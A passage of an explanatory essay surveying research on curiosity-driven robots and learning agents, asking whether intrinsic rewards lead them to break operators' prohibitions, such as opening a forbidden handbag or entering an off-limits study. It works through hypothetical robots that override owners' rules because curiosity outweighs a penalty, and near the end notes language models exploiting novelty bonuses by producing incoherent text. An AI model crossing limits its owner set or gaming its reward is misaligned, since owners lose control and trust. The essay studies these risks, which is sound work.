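Researchers on the PILLAR-Robots software have tried using language to convey the user's purpose to a robot. In *Motivational System for the Discovery of Missions in Autonomous Robots* (2025), Cerdas-Vargas, Fallas-Hernández and colleagues described a system of three language models. The first questions the user until the purpose is clear, and the second breaks the purpose into missions. The third writes a function for each mission, called a drive, that measures how far the robot is from completing it. Previously, engineers had to write the missions and drives by hand.

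The team tested the system on sorting cylinders, arranging apples by colour and stacking cylinders. They started with vague requests and scored how closely these matched a detailed statement of what the user wanted, with 1 being a perfect match. The questioning raised the score from between 0.4 and 0.5 to about 0.88. On average, 89.4% of the missions and 84.1% of the drives were valid. In a separate simulation, a robot used the system to learn to put a cylinder in a basket and succeeded at least 99% of the time.

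These are good results for a first attempt at giving a robot tasks, but none of the requests was a prohibition. If the error rates were the same for prohibitions, and the two kinds of error were independent, about one prohibition in four would go wrong before the robot moved (1 − 0.894 × 0.841 ≈ 0.25). The similarity score might also miss the worst errors, because a description that lost the word "not" could still closely resemble the original.

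A drive is also an awkward way to represent a prohibition. A drive falls as the robot approaches a target, such as the cylinder being in the basket. The rule about bags has no target, because the robot complies with it from the start and must keep complying. Baldassarre and colleagues acknowledge that their framework simplifies in a related way, by concentrating on end states and leaving aside maintaining a state or carrying out a continuing process. If a robot judged only how its actions ended, it could open a bag, look inside and close it again without any apparent violation.

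### Recognising a bag

Even if the robot has exactly the right rule, it still has to apply it to what its camera shows. Baldassarre and colleagues call this grounding. In simplified notation, the utility of an observation $o$ is

$$u(o) = U(\varphi(o))$$

where $\varphi$ translates the observation into the general terms of the desire and $U$ gives the utility of the result. For the bag rule, $U$ might be −1 for looking inside someone's bag and 0 for everything else. If $\varphi$ classifies a canvas tote as shopping, the utility of opening it is 0, and the rule does nothing to offset the robot's curiosity about what is inside.

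Prohibitions leave the robot less room for error than tasks do at this stage. Under the framework, the user counts as satisfied with an ordinary task if the robot can competently reach one state that fulfils the purpose, such as an acceptable arrangement of the fruit. But to obey a prohibition, the robot has to recognise every situation the prohibition covers.

Curiosity makes these errors more serious than one would expect from the average error rate. Suppose a robot correctly recognises 19 of the 20 bags in a house. The one it misses is probably unusual, so the robot may also receive a high novelty reward for exploring it. As the robot grows familiar with the ordinary containers, its curiosity will tend to direct it to the one bag the rule fails to protect.

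### When the bag rule competes with curiosity

The robot also has to decide between desires that conflict, which Baldassarre and colleagues call arbitration. One of their methods multiplies the utility $u_i$ of each desire by a priority $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$U_{\text{total}} = \sum_i w_i u_i$$

Suppose the rule against opening bags has a priority of 5 and a utility of −1, so that opening a bag scores −5. If curiosity has a priority of 2 and the unknown contents have a utility of 3, looking inside scores 6. The total is 1, which is better than the 0 for leaving the bag alone. The prohibition has become a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

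When the robot can pursue only one desire at a time, it could choose with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{k w_i u_i}}{\sum_j e^{k w_j u_j}}$$

where a larger $k$ makes it favour the best option more strongly. This formula never gives any option a probability of zero. If it governed a choice between tidying, with a weighted utility of 2, and opening a bag, with −3, and $k$ were 1, the robot would open the bag 0.67% of the time. At a hundred such choices a day, that would be about two bags every three days.

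A strict ordering avoids both outcomes. The robot has to satisfy its highest desires, such as safety, before it considers any others. If the prohibition belongs to the highest rank, it works much like a constraint, and no amount of curiosity can justify opening the bag. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that designers give hardwired safety and ethical needs priority over operational missions. But the robot learned the owner's rule about bags, which makes the rule a mission, and a simple version of the ordering might rank it level with tidying or even below curiosity. The designer could prevent this by hardwiring a need to obey the owner's prohibitions, whatever they turn out to be.

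Strict ordering can also be too rigid. If the owner collapsed and her medicine was in her handbag, a robot that ranked privacy above health would leave the bag closed. A robot could instead adjust its priorities as circumstances change. Romero, Bellas and Duro, in *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, worked on robots that balance their own drives. This flexibility is useful when a robot has to choose between tidying and recharging. It is riskier for prohibitions, because the robot might lower a rule's priority just when the rule blocks what it is trying to do.

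Baldassarre and colleagues imagine a robot with a mission to visit a person during the day, with a priority of 10, and a need to recharge, with a priority of 2. The robot neglects its battery by day, and one night it disturbs someone who is asleep. The user then lowers the priority of visits to 5 and gives night-time visits a negative utility, and from then on the robot leaves sleeping people alone. This is a reasonable way to correct a nuisance, but the user adds the prohibition only after the robot has disturbed someone.

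### A test with coloured cubes

In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025) tested whether a user's purpose could direct a robot's curiosity. They started from LEXA, an existing system that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict the results of actions. LEXA has one policy for exploring and another for reaching goals given as pictures. The exploring policy receives intrinsic reward when several predictors disagree about what will happen next.

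In the new version, the user states a purpose aloud, such as "Learn to manipulate blue objects." An object detector lists what is on the table, and a language model picks out the relevant objects. The arm then begins its exploration close to one of them. The exploring policy receives three rewards with equal weight, so that, leaving out the common factor,

$$r = r_{\text{disagreement}} + r_{\text{near}} + r_{\text{lifted}}$$

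The second reward is 1 when the gripper is within 15 centimetres of a relevant object and 0 otherwise. The third is 1 when the object is at least 5 centimetres above its starting height. The rewards don't specify what the robot should do with the object after that.

The robot was a simulated arm on a table with two boxes and a red, a green and a blue cube. The purpose concerned blue objects in some runs and green ones in others, and the red cube was always a distraction. After training, the researchers tested the arm on 24 goals that it hadn't been given while exploring. Six were arm postures, two were reaching for the blue or green cube, eight were pushing one of these cubes, and eight were picking one up and putting it in the correct box.

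They compared the directed arm with LEXA and with ALAN, a later system designed to change its surroundings as much as possible, which starts with its gripper near objects. ALAN's code wasn't available, so they reimplemented its main features.

The directed arm did much better than both other systems on goals involving the cube that matched its purpose. It learned to pick up that cube and place it in a box, which the other systems didn't begin to learn. It also improved at pushing the cube, although it received no reward specifically for pushing. It did somewhat worse on goals involving the other cube, and the systems differed little on posture goals.

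Each condition had only three training runs, except LEXA, which had nine. That is too few to measure the size of the benefit precisely, but chance is unlikely to explain it, because the other systems failed completely at picking and placing. Cartoni and colleagues introduced the new rewards and the new starting position together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The reward for lifting may account for much of the success at picking and placing.

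This experiment tested focus, and the researchers set no operator limits that the arm could violate. They also measured how well the arm learned each skill rather than how often it touched the other cube. Its weaker performance with that cube suggests that it practised less with it, but doesn't show that it would have left a forbidden cube alone.

The reward gives some idea of what might happen if the red cube were forbidden. In an invented example, the disagreement reward is 0.1 for the familiar blue cube and 0.8 for the red one, and the other two rewards work as in the experiment.

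| Action | Disagreement | Near blue | Blue lifted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the blue cube | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Push the red cube, away from the blue one | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Hold up the blue cube and knock the red one with it | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |

The purpose makes the red cube a poor choice by itself, but the arm would get the highest total by hitting it with the blue cube. An avoidance purpose that subtracted 1 for disturbing the red cube would reduce that total to 1.8, and the arm would instead lift the blue cube without hitting the red one. This penalty would no longer be enough if disagreement about the red cube rose above 1.1.

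### Goals that the robot discovers by achieving them

Some of the same researchers have built a physical robot whose curiosity is not directed by a purpose. In *A Motivational Architecture for Open-Ended Learning Challenges in Robots*, Romero, Baldassarre and colleagues (2025) present H-GRAIL, a system that switches between discovering new goals and improving its skill at known ones. They gave a robot arm a table with three buttons, a red cylinder and boxes, but no information about what it could do with them.

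H-GRAIL treats a change in the camera image as a potential goal, such as a button lighting up when pressed or a cylinder disappearing from view when the gripper closes around it. The robot could discover six such goals, and some depended on others. For example, it had to grasp the cylinder before putting it in a box. To find more goals, the robot used skills it had already learned and returned to starting positions that had led to discoveries before.

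Over ten runs of 1,500 rounds each, H-GRAIL found and learned the goals faster than two simpler versions. It also adapted better when the researchers removed the orange button and added another box halfway through. The result suggests that a curious robot can reorganise its learning when a goal becomes impossible. It is less informative about prohibitions, because a forbidden button left on the table would still light up when pressed.

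To stop a robot using H-GRAIL from doing something forbidden even once, a purpose has to influence exploration itself, as it does in the experiment with the cubes. A goal gets onto the robot's list only after the robot has caused the change it describes. For example, lifting the flap of a bag changes the picture, so opening bags could become a goal the first time the robot did it. A rule that deletes forbidden goals before the robot chooses what to practise would be easy to add, but it would only stop the robot from opening bags again.

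### Lower risk without a guarantee

The main objection to directing curiosity is that it makes violations less likely without ruling them out. How serious this is depends on how much harm a single violation could do. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance each day of entering the study, and directing its curiosity to the kitchen reduces this to 0.1%. Over 1,000 days, the expected number of violations falls from ten to one, which would be good enough for an owner who merely dislikes having the robot in the study. But the chance of at least one violation is still 63%. If a single visit could destroy something irreplaceable, the owner would also need a barrier.

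Directing curiosity by the user's purpose may even make violations more likely when the limit concerns something relevant to that purpose. If the owner asks the robot to learn to tidy the hall, a language model that picks out relevant objects may well include the handbag on the floor. A robot trained like the one with the cubes would then earn a reward for approaching the bag and another for lifting it. If the owner has forbidden the robot to touch bags, lifting it is a violation, but not necessarily unsanctioned exploration. The reward for lifting doesn't fade as the bag becomes familiar, so the robot would still be rewarded for picking it up when it had nothing left to learn.

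Supporters can reply that directing curiosity was never meant to do everything, and that ranking prohibitions strictly above other goals could make them binding in a way that weighted rewards do not. This is a good reply, but it brings their view much closer to the case for enforced limits, and the robot still has to understand the prohibition and recognise what it covers. Directing curiosity and enforcing limits could work better together than either would alone. If a filter stops 95% of attempts to enter the study, ten attempts lead to 0.5 violations on average. If directing the robot's curiosity cut the attempts to one, the average would fall to 0.05, and the filter would interrupt the robot's learning less often.

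However, directing curiosity by the user's purpose sacrifices too much skill if the aim is only to enforce one narrow limit. In the experiment with the cubes, the arm lost skill with an object that nobody had forbidden, because it wasn't part of the purpose. An owner who wants a generally capable robot that leaves bags alone would also give up much of its skill with other objects.

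## Does curiosity cause more violations, and what do limits cost in learning?

The arm with the cubes lost some skill when its curiosity was narrowed to a particular purpose, but it had no operator limits to violate. An older experiment with a robot hand addresses the question more directly, because the researchers measured both how hard the hand hit things and how well it learned, with and without curiosity.

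Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a robot to handle objects gently while it was still learning. They used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 20 motors that pull tendons. The tendons wear out, so a hard blow can damage the hand as well as whatever it hits. They trained both a simulated and a physical hand, with touch sensors in the fingertips and a single block within reach.

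They considered capping the force of the motors but chose a penalty instead. Hammering a nail takes a moment of high force, and a cap high enough to allow it would let the hand use the same force the rest of the time. Limiting the total force over a task would require knowing in advance how much the task needs.

### Pain and curiosity about pain

The penalty depends on sudden increases in force. If $f_t$ is the force on a fingertip at time $t$, the impact is

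$$m_t = \max(0,\ f_{t+1} - f_t)$$

A finger that goes from 0 to 20 newtons in one step has an impact of 20. If it builds up to the same force evenly over 20 steps, which takes the hand one second, no impact exceeds 1. Each fingertip then incurs a penalty of

$$p = -\frac{m}{1 + e^{-2(m-2)}}$$

which is close to zero for a light touch and close to the whole impact for a hard blow. The team describes it as a pain signal.

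They tried two kinds of surprise as the curiosity reward. For general surprise, five neural networks predicted the hand's next joint positions, joint speeds and touch readings, and the hand earned more the less likely they had considered the actual result. For penalty-based surprise, the networks predicted only the penalty. If $s$ is the surprise at a penalty $p$, the hand received a mixture of the two,

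$$a\,s + (1-a)\,p$$

where the weight $a$ shrinks as the penalty grows. The table shows the mixture for one fingertip under one of the team's settings.

| Impact | Size of penalty | Weight on surprise | Weight on penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 newton | 0.12 | 98% | 2% |
| 2 newtons | 1.00 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 newtons | 2.64 | 22% | 78% |
| 5 newtons | 4.99 | under 1% | over 99% |

The hand can therefore earn a reward for learning what light contact does, but almost none for investigating hard blows. The team reasoned that the hand only needs to learn that a hard blow is bad, not exactly how bad.

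### What the hand learned

Huang and colleagues first let the simulated hand explore without a task. With general surprise as its only reward, its hardest impact in a run was typically between 5 and 15 newtons. With the penalty added, it was typically between 0 and 5 newtons for both kinds of surprise. These figures leave out runs in which the hand touched nothing. But general surprise led to unusual finger positions and little contact, while penalty-based surprise led to more contact, most of it gentle.

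The team then gave the hand a task reward of 1 for pressing the block with more than 5 newtons. When trained on this reward alone, the hand learned quickly but struck the block hard. With the penalty added and no curiosity, it learned to avoid touching anything, because it kept running into penalties before it had ever earned the task reward. General surprise didn't solve this problem, but with penalty-based surprise the hand learned to press the block gently, about as fast as it had learned without any penalty.

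In a harder version, the block broke if an impact exceeded 3 newtons. Breaking it ended the attempt and lost 0.5 points, while success earned 5 points. The hand still had to reach 5 newtons, so it had to build up the force over at least two steps. This time the task reward alone failed too, because the hand broke the block a few times and then learned to avoid all contact. It did better with the impact penalty, and it learned fastest when the team added penalty-based surprise.

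The physical hand pressed a foam block attached to a force sensor. It had only 25,000 training steps, versus 500,000 in simulation, so the team made it learn from each step ten times as fast. Penalty-based surprise again gave the best results on both tasks. With general surprise, the hand kept exploring its own complicated movements and struggled to learn the simple press.

The team trained each version five times in simulation and three times on the real hand, which is too few runs to say precisely how much better one reward is than another. But the main failure clearly occurs because the penalty arrives before the reward, and it would probably recur in other tasks that require contact.

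### Support for both sides

The blows of up to 15 newtons support a pessimistic view of curiosity. Huang and colleagues concluded that this kind of curiosity isn't practical on real robots if the robot or the objects around it can wear out. The case of the hand that stopped touching things is more favorable to curiosity, because the limit stopped the hand from learning and a different kind of curiosity restored the learning without the hard blows.

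However, the experiment doesn't establish that curiosity increased the number of hard blows. In the test without a task, the team didn't compare the curious hand with one without curiosity. On the physical machine, a hand that moved at random also often hit the block with more than 5 newtons of force, and in simulation the task reward alone produced hard blows. To show that the prospect of learning was the cause, the team would have needed to test whether a hand that could already predict the results of hitting things hard still hit them hard.

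A force threshold is also different from a prohibition. The hand had to touch the block to do its job, whereas a robot told never to touch a vase doesn't need to learn to touch it gently. Under that kind of rule, the hand that avoided all contact would have complied fully.

A reward for penalty-based surprise could even backfire with a prohibition, because the hand earns it only when it incurs a penalty. Suppose a household robot loses 0.1 points for leaning around the study door and 5 points for going in. This kind of reward would give it a reason to practise leaning around the door. The designer can change the weights, but the team notes that settings that make the task easier to learn also lead to harder impacts on average. They consider that trade reasonable because a more important task can justify more force. An owner who has put a handbag off limits is unlikely to agree.

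### Dancing with skulls

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) gives a more suggestive example of curiosity drawing an agent towards danger. In its method, one neural network learns to copy the output of a second, fixed network, and the agent is rewarded where the copy is poor, which tends to be in unfamiliar situations. The researchers tried it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which points are rare and the player must get past many traps.

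Once the agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often began to interact with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off bridges that kept disappearing. The researchers suggest that such situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. This is close to the pessimists' argument that whatever an agent avoids stays novel.

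However, the skull endangered only the agent's own character, and nobody had told the agent to avoid it. The researchers also described behaviour they had noticed and did not compare how often agents took such risks with and without the novelty reward.

### Curiosity against the task

There is more systematic evidence on a milder problem, that curiosity can distract an agent from what its operator wants. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared agents on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs of each method per game. They estimated a 0.49 probability (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52) that an agent with the novelty reward from random network distillation would beat one trained on the score alone. Across all the games, then, curiosity was about as likely to hurt as to help. It helped greatly in *Montezuma's Revenge* and did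 harm in *James Bond*.

A small test world shows how the harm happens. The agent earned a point for every step it spent at a spot near the top of the map. A corridor at the bottom contained red dots, which moved to new places in every episode and so never became familiar. The dots distracted the curious agent, so it earned fewer points than an agent with no curiosity.

The team's solution, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), treats the task as a constraint on curiosity. The agent maximises both kinds of reward together, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone:

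$$\max_{\pi} J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi')$$

Here $J_E$ is the expected task reward and $J_{E+I}$ the expected total. Nobody knows the best possible task reward in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on task reward alone for comparison. When the curious policy earns less task reward than the second, the algorithm puts more weight on the task. In the world with the red dots, this weight fell while the agent was searching and rose after it found the rewarded spot.

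With EIPO, the probability of beating the agent trained on the score alone rose to 0.65. EIPO had a 0.59 probability of beating the simpler approach of steadily reducing curiosity over time. In *Carnival*, for instance, the agent improved late in training as EIPO gave curiosity more weight, which a fixed schedule of reductions would have prevented. In the games where plain curiosity already helped, EIPO did at least about as well, so restraining curiosity didn't noticeably reduce its benefits.

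These results show that a curiosity reward can change which behaviour an agent settles on, to the operator's disadvantage. They don't show violations, because the red dots weren't forbidden and losing points doesn't break a limit. But curiosity could lead an agent to break a limit in the same way if that limit exists only as a penalty within the task reward.

### Corrections that keep the task first

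This is still a problem. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an uncorrected novelty bonus can make finding new things more valuable than finishing the task. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that designers usually set a fixed weight on curiosity by hand, although the right balance may vary between tasks, stages of training and even situations.

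Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, present ADOPS, a method for correcting curiosity rewards. ADOPS estimates how good each action is for the task alone. If an action is worse for the task than what the agent would normally do, but curiosity makes it look better, ADOPS cuts the curiosity reward until the action looks worse again. If curiosity makes a good action look bad, ADOPS raises the curiosity reward. Otherwise it leaves it unchanged. The paper proves that an agent trained this way ends up with an optimal policy for the task, provided that training converges and the estimates are accurate.

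Tests on *Montezuma's Revenge* compared ADOPS with earlier corrections, which impaired learning. One of these lets the agent collect curiosity rewards throughout an episode, then cancels them with a deduction at the end. Because the agent discounts later rewards, the deduction has to be much larger than the original rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and an episode of 1,000 steps, one point of curiosity reward at the start requires a deduction of about 23,000 points at the end. Agents trained with this correction never scored in the game.

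Another correction gradually reduces curiosity to zero by halfway through training. Agents trained this way did well early on, but their scores dropped sharply as the halfway point approached and never recovered. ADOPS avoided this drop. Its most successful version, which phases in the correction as the agent's estimates improve, beat plain curiosity over 20 runs of each method ($p = 0.038$).

ADOPS could help with the study door. If the 10-point penalty for going in were part of the task reward, ADOPS would reduce the curiosity reward until staying out was the better choice. The designer therefore wouldn't need to guess how interesting the room might be.

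But the guarantee covers only the policy at the end of training, and the robot might enter the study many times before then. It also doesn't enforce limits that the task reward leaves out, so the robot could still take the laundry through the study to save time.

### When a limit is cheap

Some constrained learning methods reduce violations with little or no loss of performance. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) presents one such method, MICE, designed for agents that underestimate how unsafe their actions will be. MICE adds a penalty based on a memory of past dangers, which warns the agent before it reaches a hazard.

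On Safety Gym, MICE had significantly fewer violations than the comparison methods, with similar or better task performance. On another set of simulated tasks, it committed no violations during training and learned about as fast as the others or faster. When a fixed penalty replaced the remembered one, a penalty of 5 led to more violations than a penalty of 3, so making the penalty larger doesn't reliably make an agent safer.

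ActSafe, too, had far fewer violations than its competitors and earned slightly less reward. Baranes and Oudeyer found that setting bounds on a simulated robot's goals improved its learning. In these cases, the agents could learn what they needed without crossing the limit. The robot hand couldn't, because its task required contact, which was penalized. This fits the earlier argument that a limit reduces learning only slightly unless the robot's tasks require what the limit forbids.

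### Electric pens

Huang and colleagues took the idea of curiosity about pain partly from psychology. In *The Pandora Effect* (2016), Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan report four experiments on whether people will expose themselves to unpleasant things just to find out what happens.

In one experiment, 54 students waited for what they thought was the real study. The researchers showed them some pens, supposedly left over from earlier work, and told the students they could click them to pass the time. Some gave an electric shock, of about 60 volts according to Pacific Standard's *Aren’t You Dying to Know What This Story Is About?* Half the students saw five pens with red stickers, which gave shocks, and five with green stickers, which didn't. The others saw ten pens with yellow stickers and knew only that some gave shocks.

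The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* reports that students who knew which pens would shock them clicked about one green pen and two red ones on average, while those who didn't know clicked about five yellow ones. The difference in shocks was smaller than the difference in clicks. If half the yellow pens gave shocks, five clicks would mean about 2.5 shocks, compared with two for the students who knew. In a second experiment, students who saw pens of all three colours also clicked more of the uncertain yellow ones.

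In the third experiment, students saw 48 buttons on a screen, each of which played the sound of either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. They pressed about 39 buttons on average when 44 were marked only with a question mark, and about 28 when only four were. Those who pressed more buttons felt worse afterwards. In the last experiment, people could reveal hidden pictures of unpleasant insects, and they revealed fewer if they first had to predict how they would feel about it.

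These experiments support the pessimists' intuition that uncertainty can attract a learner even when it expects harm. As with the robot hand, however, they don't show whether curiosity leads a learner to break limits, because the students had permission to click the pens. The students also had little else to do, rather like a robot that has run out of permitted things to explore.

Later research is more mixed. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, people could choose among four types of electric shock, including a strong one and one of unpredictable strength. They showed no clear preference for the unpredictable shock, but a large majority tried all four types. Fewer people shocked themselves in a second study, where they could try each strength beforehand, as one would expect if they were doing it to learn what the shocks felt like. The two studies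 may have differed in other ways, however. *Curiosity or savouring?* found that people were more curious about gains than losses, but that their curiosity about both increased with uncertainty. The prospect of a bad outcome seems to weaken human curiosity without removing it.

### Children and risky play

Huang's team also drew on research into risky play, which is thrilling play that might hurt a child, such as climbing trees, play fighting or exploring out of adults' sight. If children learn to handle danger by facing a little of it, strict limits could stop them from learning some of what would keep them safe later.

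Brussoni, Gibbons and colleagues (2015), in *What is the Relationship between Risky Outdoor Play and Health in Children?*, reviewed 21 papers and found mostly positive effects, especially on physical activity. They also noted that falls at playgrounds in Canada put about 2,500 children aged 14 and under in hospital each year, 81% of them with fractures.

*Outdoor risky play and health-related outcomes in children aged 3–12 years* (Ramsden, Jerebine and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger review, covering 74 studies. Risky play in general was associated with better health, but the effects were small, and only four of the quantitative studies were of high quality. The review provides little evidence about learning to handle danger, because only two studies measured injuries or skill at handling risk.

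One was a survey covering 862 children aged three to five, in which those who tried more kinds of risky play had more injuries. Among children with good self-control, though, the variety of their risky play made little difference to how often they got hurt. The other tested a programme of risky play at school with 76 children. The programme improved their scores on a computer test of spotting risks, but observers saw no improvement in how they handled risk in the playground. Together, the studies give only weak support to the idea that a robot would learn caution from small accidents. The self-control result does resemble the hand's, because exploration did less damage when something else restrained it.

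Researchers who favour risky play still support some limits. They distinguish a risk, which a child can recognise and weigh up, from a hazard, which the child can't. The *2025 Position statement on active outdoor play* (2025) recommends places that offer uncertainty without hazards. Similarly, a designer could let a robot find out for itself how hard to grip a plastic cup, but use a barrier to keep it away from the stairs. The distinction is less useful for a limit on opening handbags, because opening one endangers neither the robot nor the bag.

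Research on children also shows why a low accident count can be misleading. Between 1994/95 and 2011/12, the rate of hospital admissions for playground injuries among Canadian children fell from 45.8 to 32.7 per 100,000. Brussoni and colleagues suggest that safety measures may have contributed, but so may children spending less time at playgrounds, perhaps because the playgrounds had become less fun. A count of a robot's violations needs the same caution, since the robot hand that learned to avoid all contact also had very few hard impacts.

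## Does curiosity persist after deployment?

Most of the experiments so far measured agents that were still learning. An owner gets the robot later, when the manufacturer may already have switched off the curiosity reward. The robot could run on a frozen policy, or it could keep learning with the reward still on. It might also have learned a habit of exploring, which could continue after the reward is switched off.

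### A frozen policy

A robot with a frozen policy receives no reward in the owner's home, and nothing that happens there changes the policy. Its behaviour may also show no trace of curiosity. For example, the exploration bonus in *PC-MLP* (2021) should shrink to zero once the agent has explored everything, leaving the task reward to determine the final behaviour.

In some tasks the bonus doesn't change the best policy, even at full strength. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* proves this for an agent that has to reproduce a dictated sequence. Every further correct symbol can only add to the curiosity reward, so the best policies for the task are also the best with the bonus included, as long as the agent doesn't discount later rewards too heavily. But curiosity and the owner's wishes do conflict when the owner has put an interesting study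 off limits.

A bonus can also outlast the novelty it rewarded. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that a bonus for reaching new areas persists in the agent's estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Suppose engineers train a robot in a mock-up home and usually keep the study shut, so the robot visits the study only 4 times and the kitchen 100 times. The $N$th visit to a room earns $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the robot values each room at its average reward so far. It then values the study at 0.70 and the kitchen at 0.19. If the engineers freeze the policy, the robot will keep preferring the study. If it kept learning instead, its estimate for the study would fall as its visits added up.

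Those daily visits would break the owner's rule, but they wouldn't be unsanctioned exploration, since the robot would go in even if it had nothing left to learn there.

Designers have their own reasons to avoid curiosity that persists after deployment. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* recommends intrinsic rewards that fall to zero automatically as the agent learns how its environment works.

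### An agent that keeps learning

If the curiosity reward stays on after deployment, the earlier arguments about forbidden places also apply in the owner's home. Every room there is new to the robot, so a penalty that was large enough in the laboratory may be too small.

The drive would weaken in a home that never changed. Viteri and colleagues show that, for their machine with the alarm and the display, the average count-based reward per step approaches zero under every policy, although the total grows without limit. A robot that earned $1/\sqrt{N}$ for each visit to a single room would collect about 199 in its first 10,000 visits, or 0.02 per visit. But new parcels, guests and bags keep arriving in real homes, and those that the robot may not touch stay unfamiliar.

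A manufacturer could avoid the problem by shipping the robot without the policy it uses to explore. This would be possible with LEXA, for example, which has separate policies for exploring and for reaching goals. But then the robot would not learn new skills by exploring its new home, which is much of the purpose of open-ended learning.

An agent can keep learning even when its neural network is frozen. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, describe WorldLLM, a system that never changes its language model's weights. It keeps written hypotheses about how its environment responds, revises them after each observation and chooses actions entirely by intrinsic reward. A household robot built this way would be curious in use, even if its manufacturer could truthfully say that the network no longer learns.

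### A habit of exploring

Suppose engineers train a robot in thousands of simulated homes, each with cups and keys in different places. A robot that looks around before starting a chore will finish more chores, so training on task reward alone can teach it to explore. After deployment, the robot's policy no longer changes, but its actions can depend on what it has seen since it was switched on. The robot can therefore explore a new home at first and stop once it has found what it needs. Meta-reinforcement learning aims for something like this by training an agent whose fixed policy works like a learning algorithm.

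This kind of exploration should depend on what earned reward in training. If opening doors helped the robot find lost keys, it may open the study door while looking for keys and leave it shut while folding towels. If it instead learned the habit from a curiosity reward, it might open the door even when it has no chore to do.

There is some evidence that engineers can train the second kind of habit on purpose. Amayuelas and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a policy to seek whatever would most improve the predictions of a fixed model that learned only from its recent input. The method worked only when the agent's actions didn't change the environment, which is a serious restriction for a robot that moves cups.

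### Why a training reward isn't automatically a goal

Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but the policy needn't contain a representation of the reward. It only has to produce behaviour that earned reward in the situations that came up during training.

Different policies can pass that test. A robot rewarded for novelty might learn to open any closed door, to approach brightly coloured objects, or to compare what it sees with what it remembers and go where the two differ. In training homes full of closed doors and colourful toys, all three policies might earn about the same reward. In the owner's home, the door-opening robot would enter the study whenever the door was shut, however well it knew the room. The robot that approaches bright objects would ignore a drab study. Only the robot that compares the room with its memory would behave as though novelty were its goal, and it would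 stop going in after a few visits.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the same gap between reward and goal with people who use birth control, although evolution rewarded reproduction. A curiosity reward could still become a goal. A robot trained in enough varied homes might well end up seeking novelty in general, because no simpler habit would earn as much reward. But researchers would have to establish that from the robot's behaviour, since knowing how it was trained isn't enough.

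### Curiosity rewards for language models

Much of the evidence about deployed agents crossing limits comes from language models, so it matters whether developers train them to be curious. Since 2025, researchers have tested many ways to do this. In the usual set-up, a model writes several answers to a maths problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Models trained this way tend to settle too early on a few familiar lines of reasoning, so researchers add a curiosity bonus to keep them trying others.

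For an answer of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words) $o_1, \dots, o_T$ to a question $q$, the bonus for unlikely text in *CDE* is

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gave to each token. An answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.9 earns a bonus of 0.11, and one whose tokens each had a probability of 0.5 earns 0.69. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, and compared several schedules for the bonus.

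| Curiosity bonus during training | Average score on four maths tests |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 |
| Reduced in a straight line | 48.7 |
| Reduced along a cosine curve | 49.7 |
| Strong at first, then removed abruptly | 50.6 |

The constant bonus gave no benefit on average, and the best schedule removed the bonus before training ended. The differences are small and come from a single model, but they suggest that developers have a reason to switch curiosity off before release even if they don't care about operators' limits.

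*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewards novelty with a method called MERCI. Exact counts are useless for text because a model almost never writes the same long passage twice. MERCI instead trains a second network to predict random coin flips, scored +1 or −1, which are drawn afresh each time a piece of reasoning occurs. The network's best prediction is the average of the flips so far. After $n$ occurrences, the expected square of that average is $1/n$, so the count can be estimated from the network's output. Similar passages share this estimate.

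With MERCI, average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 40.5% to 42.2% under one standard training method and from 42.2% to 44.9% under another. MERCI also limits how much curiosity can affect training. Suppose an answer scores −1 because it is worse than the model's other attempts. With the limit set at one half, novelty can raise that score to −0.5 at most, so training still makes the answer less likely. *ExTra* (2026) is stricter and rewards novelty only in correct answers. A robot designer could similarly give the curiosity reward only for episodes without violations, although the robot might need many attempts to learn which episodes those were.

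Models can also exploit these bonuses. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can raise its novelty score under CDE by producing incoherent text. MERCI has a filter that withholds the bonus for meaningless repetition, needless code and rare characters.

Other methods measure novelty inside the model. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) rewards answers whose internal representations differ from those of earlier answers. The same measure can pick a varied set of answers from a model that has finished training, so software can favour novel answers during use without rewarding the model. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds this kind of bonus to its main reward, with a weight of only 0.1.

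Most of these rewards are based on the model's own text. Amayuelas and colleagues object to calling them curiosity, because a model can earn them without learning anything about how the world responds to its actions. A model trained with these rewards may write more varied proofs, but the training gives it no obvious reason to open a forbidden folder.

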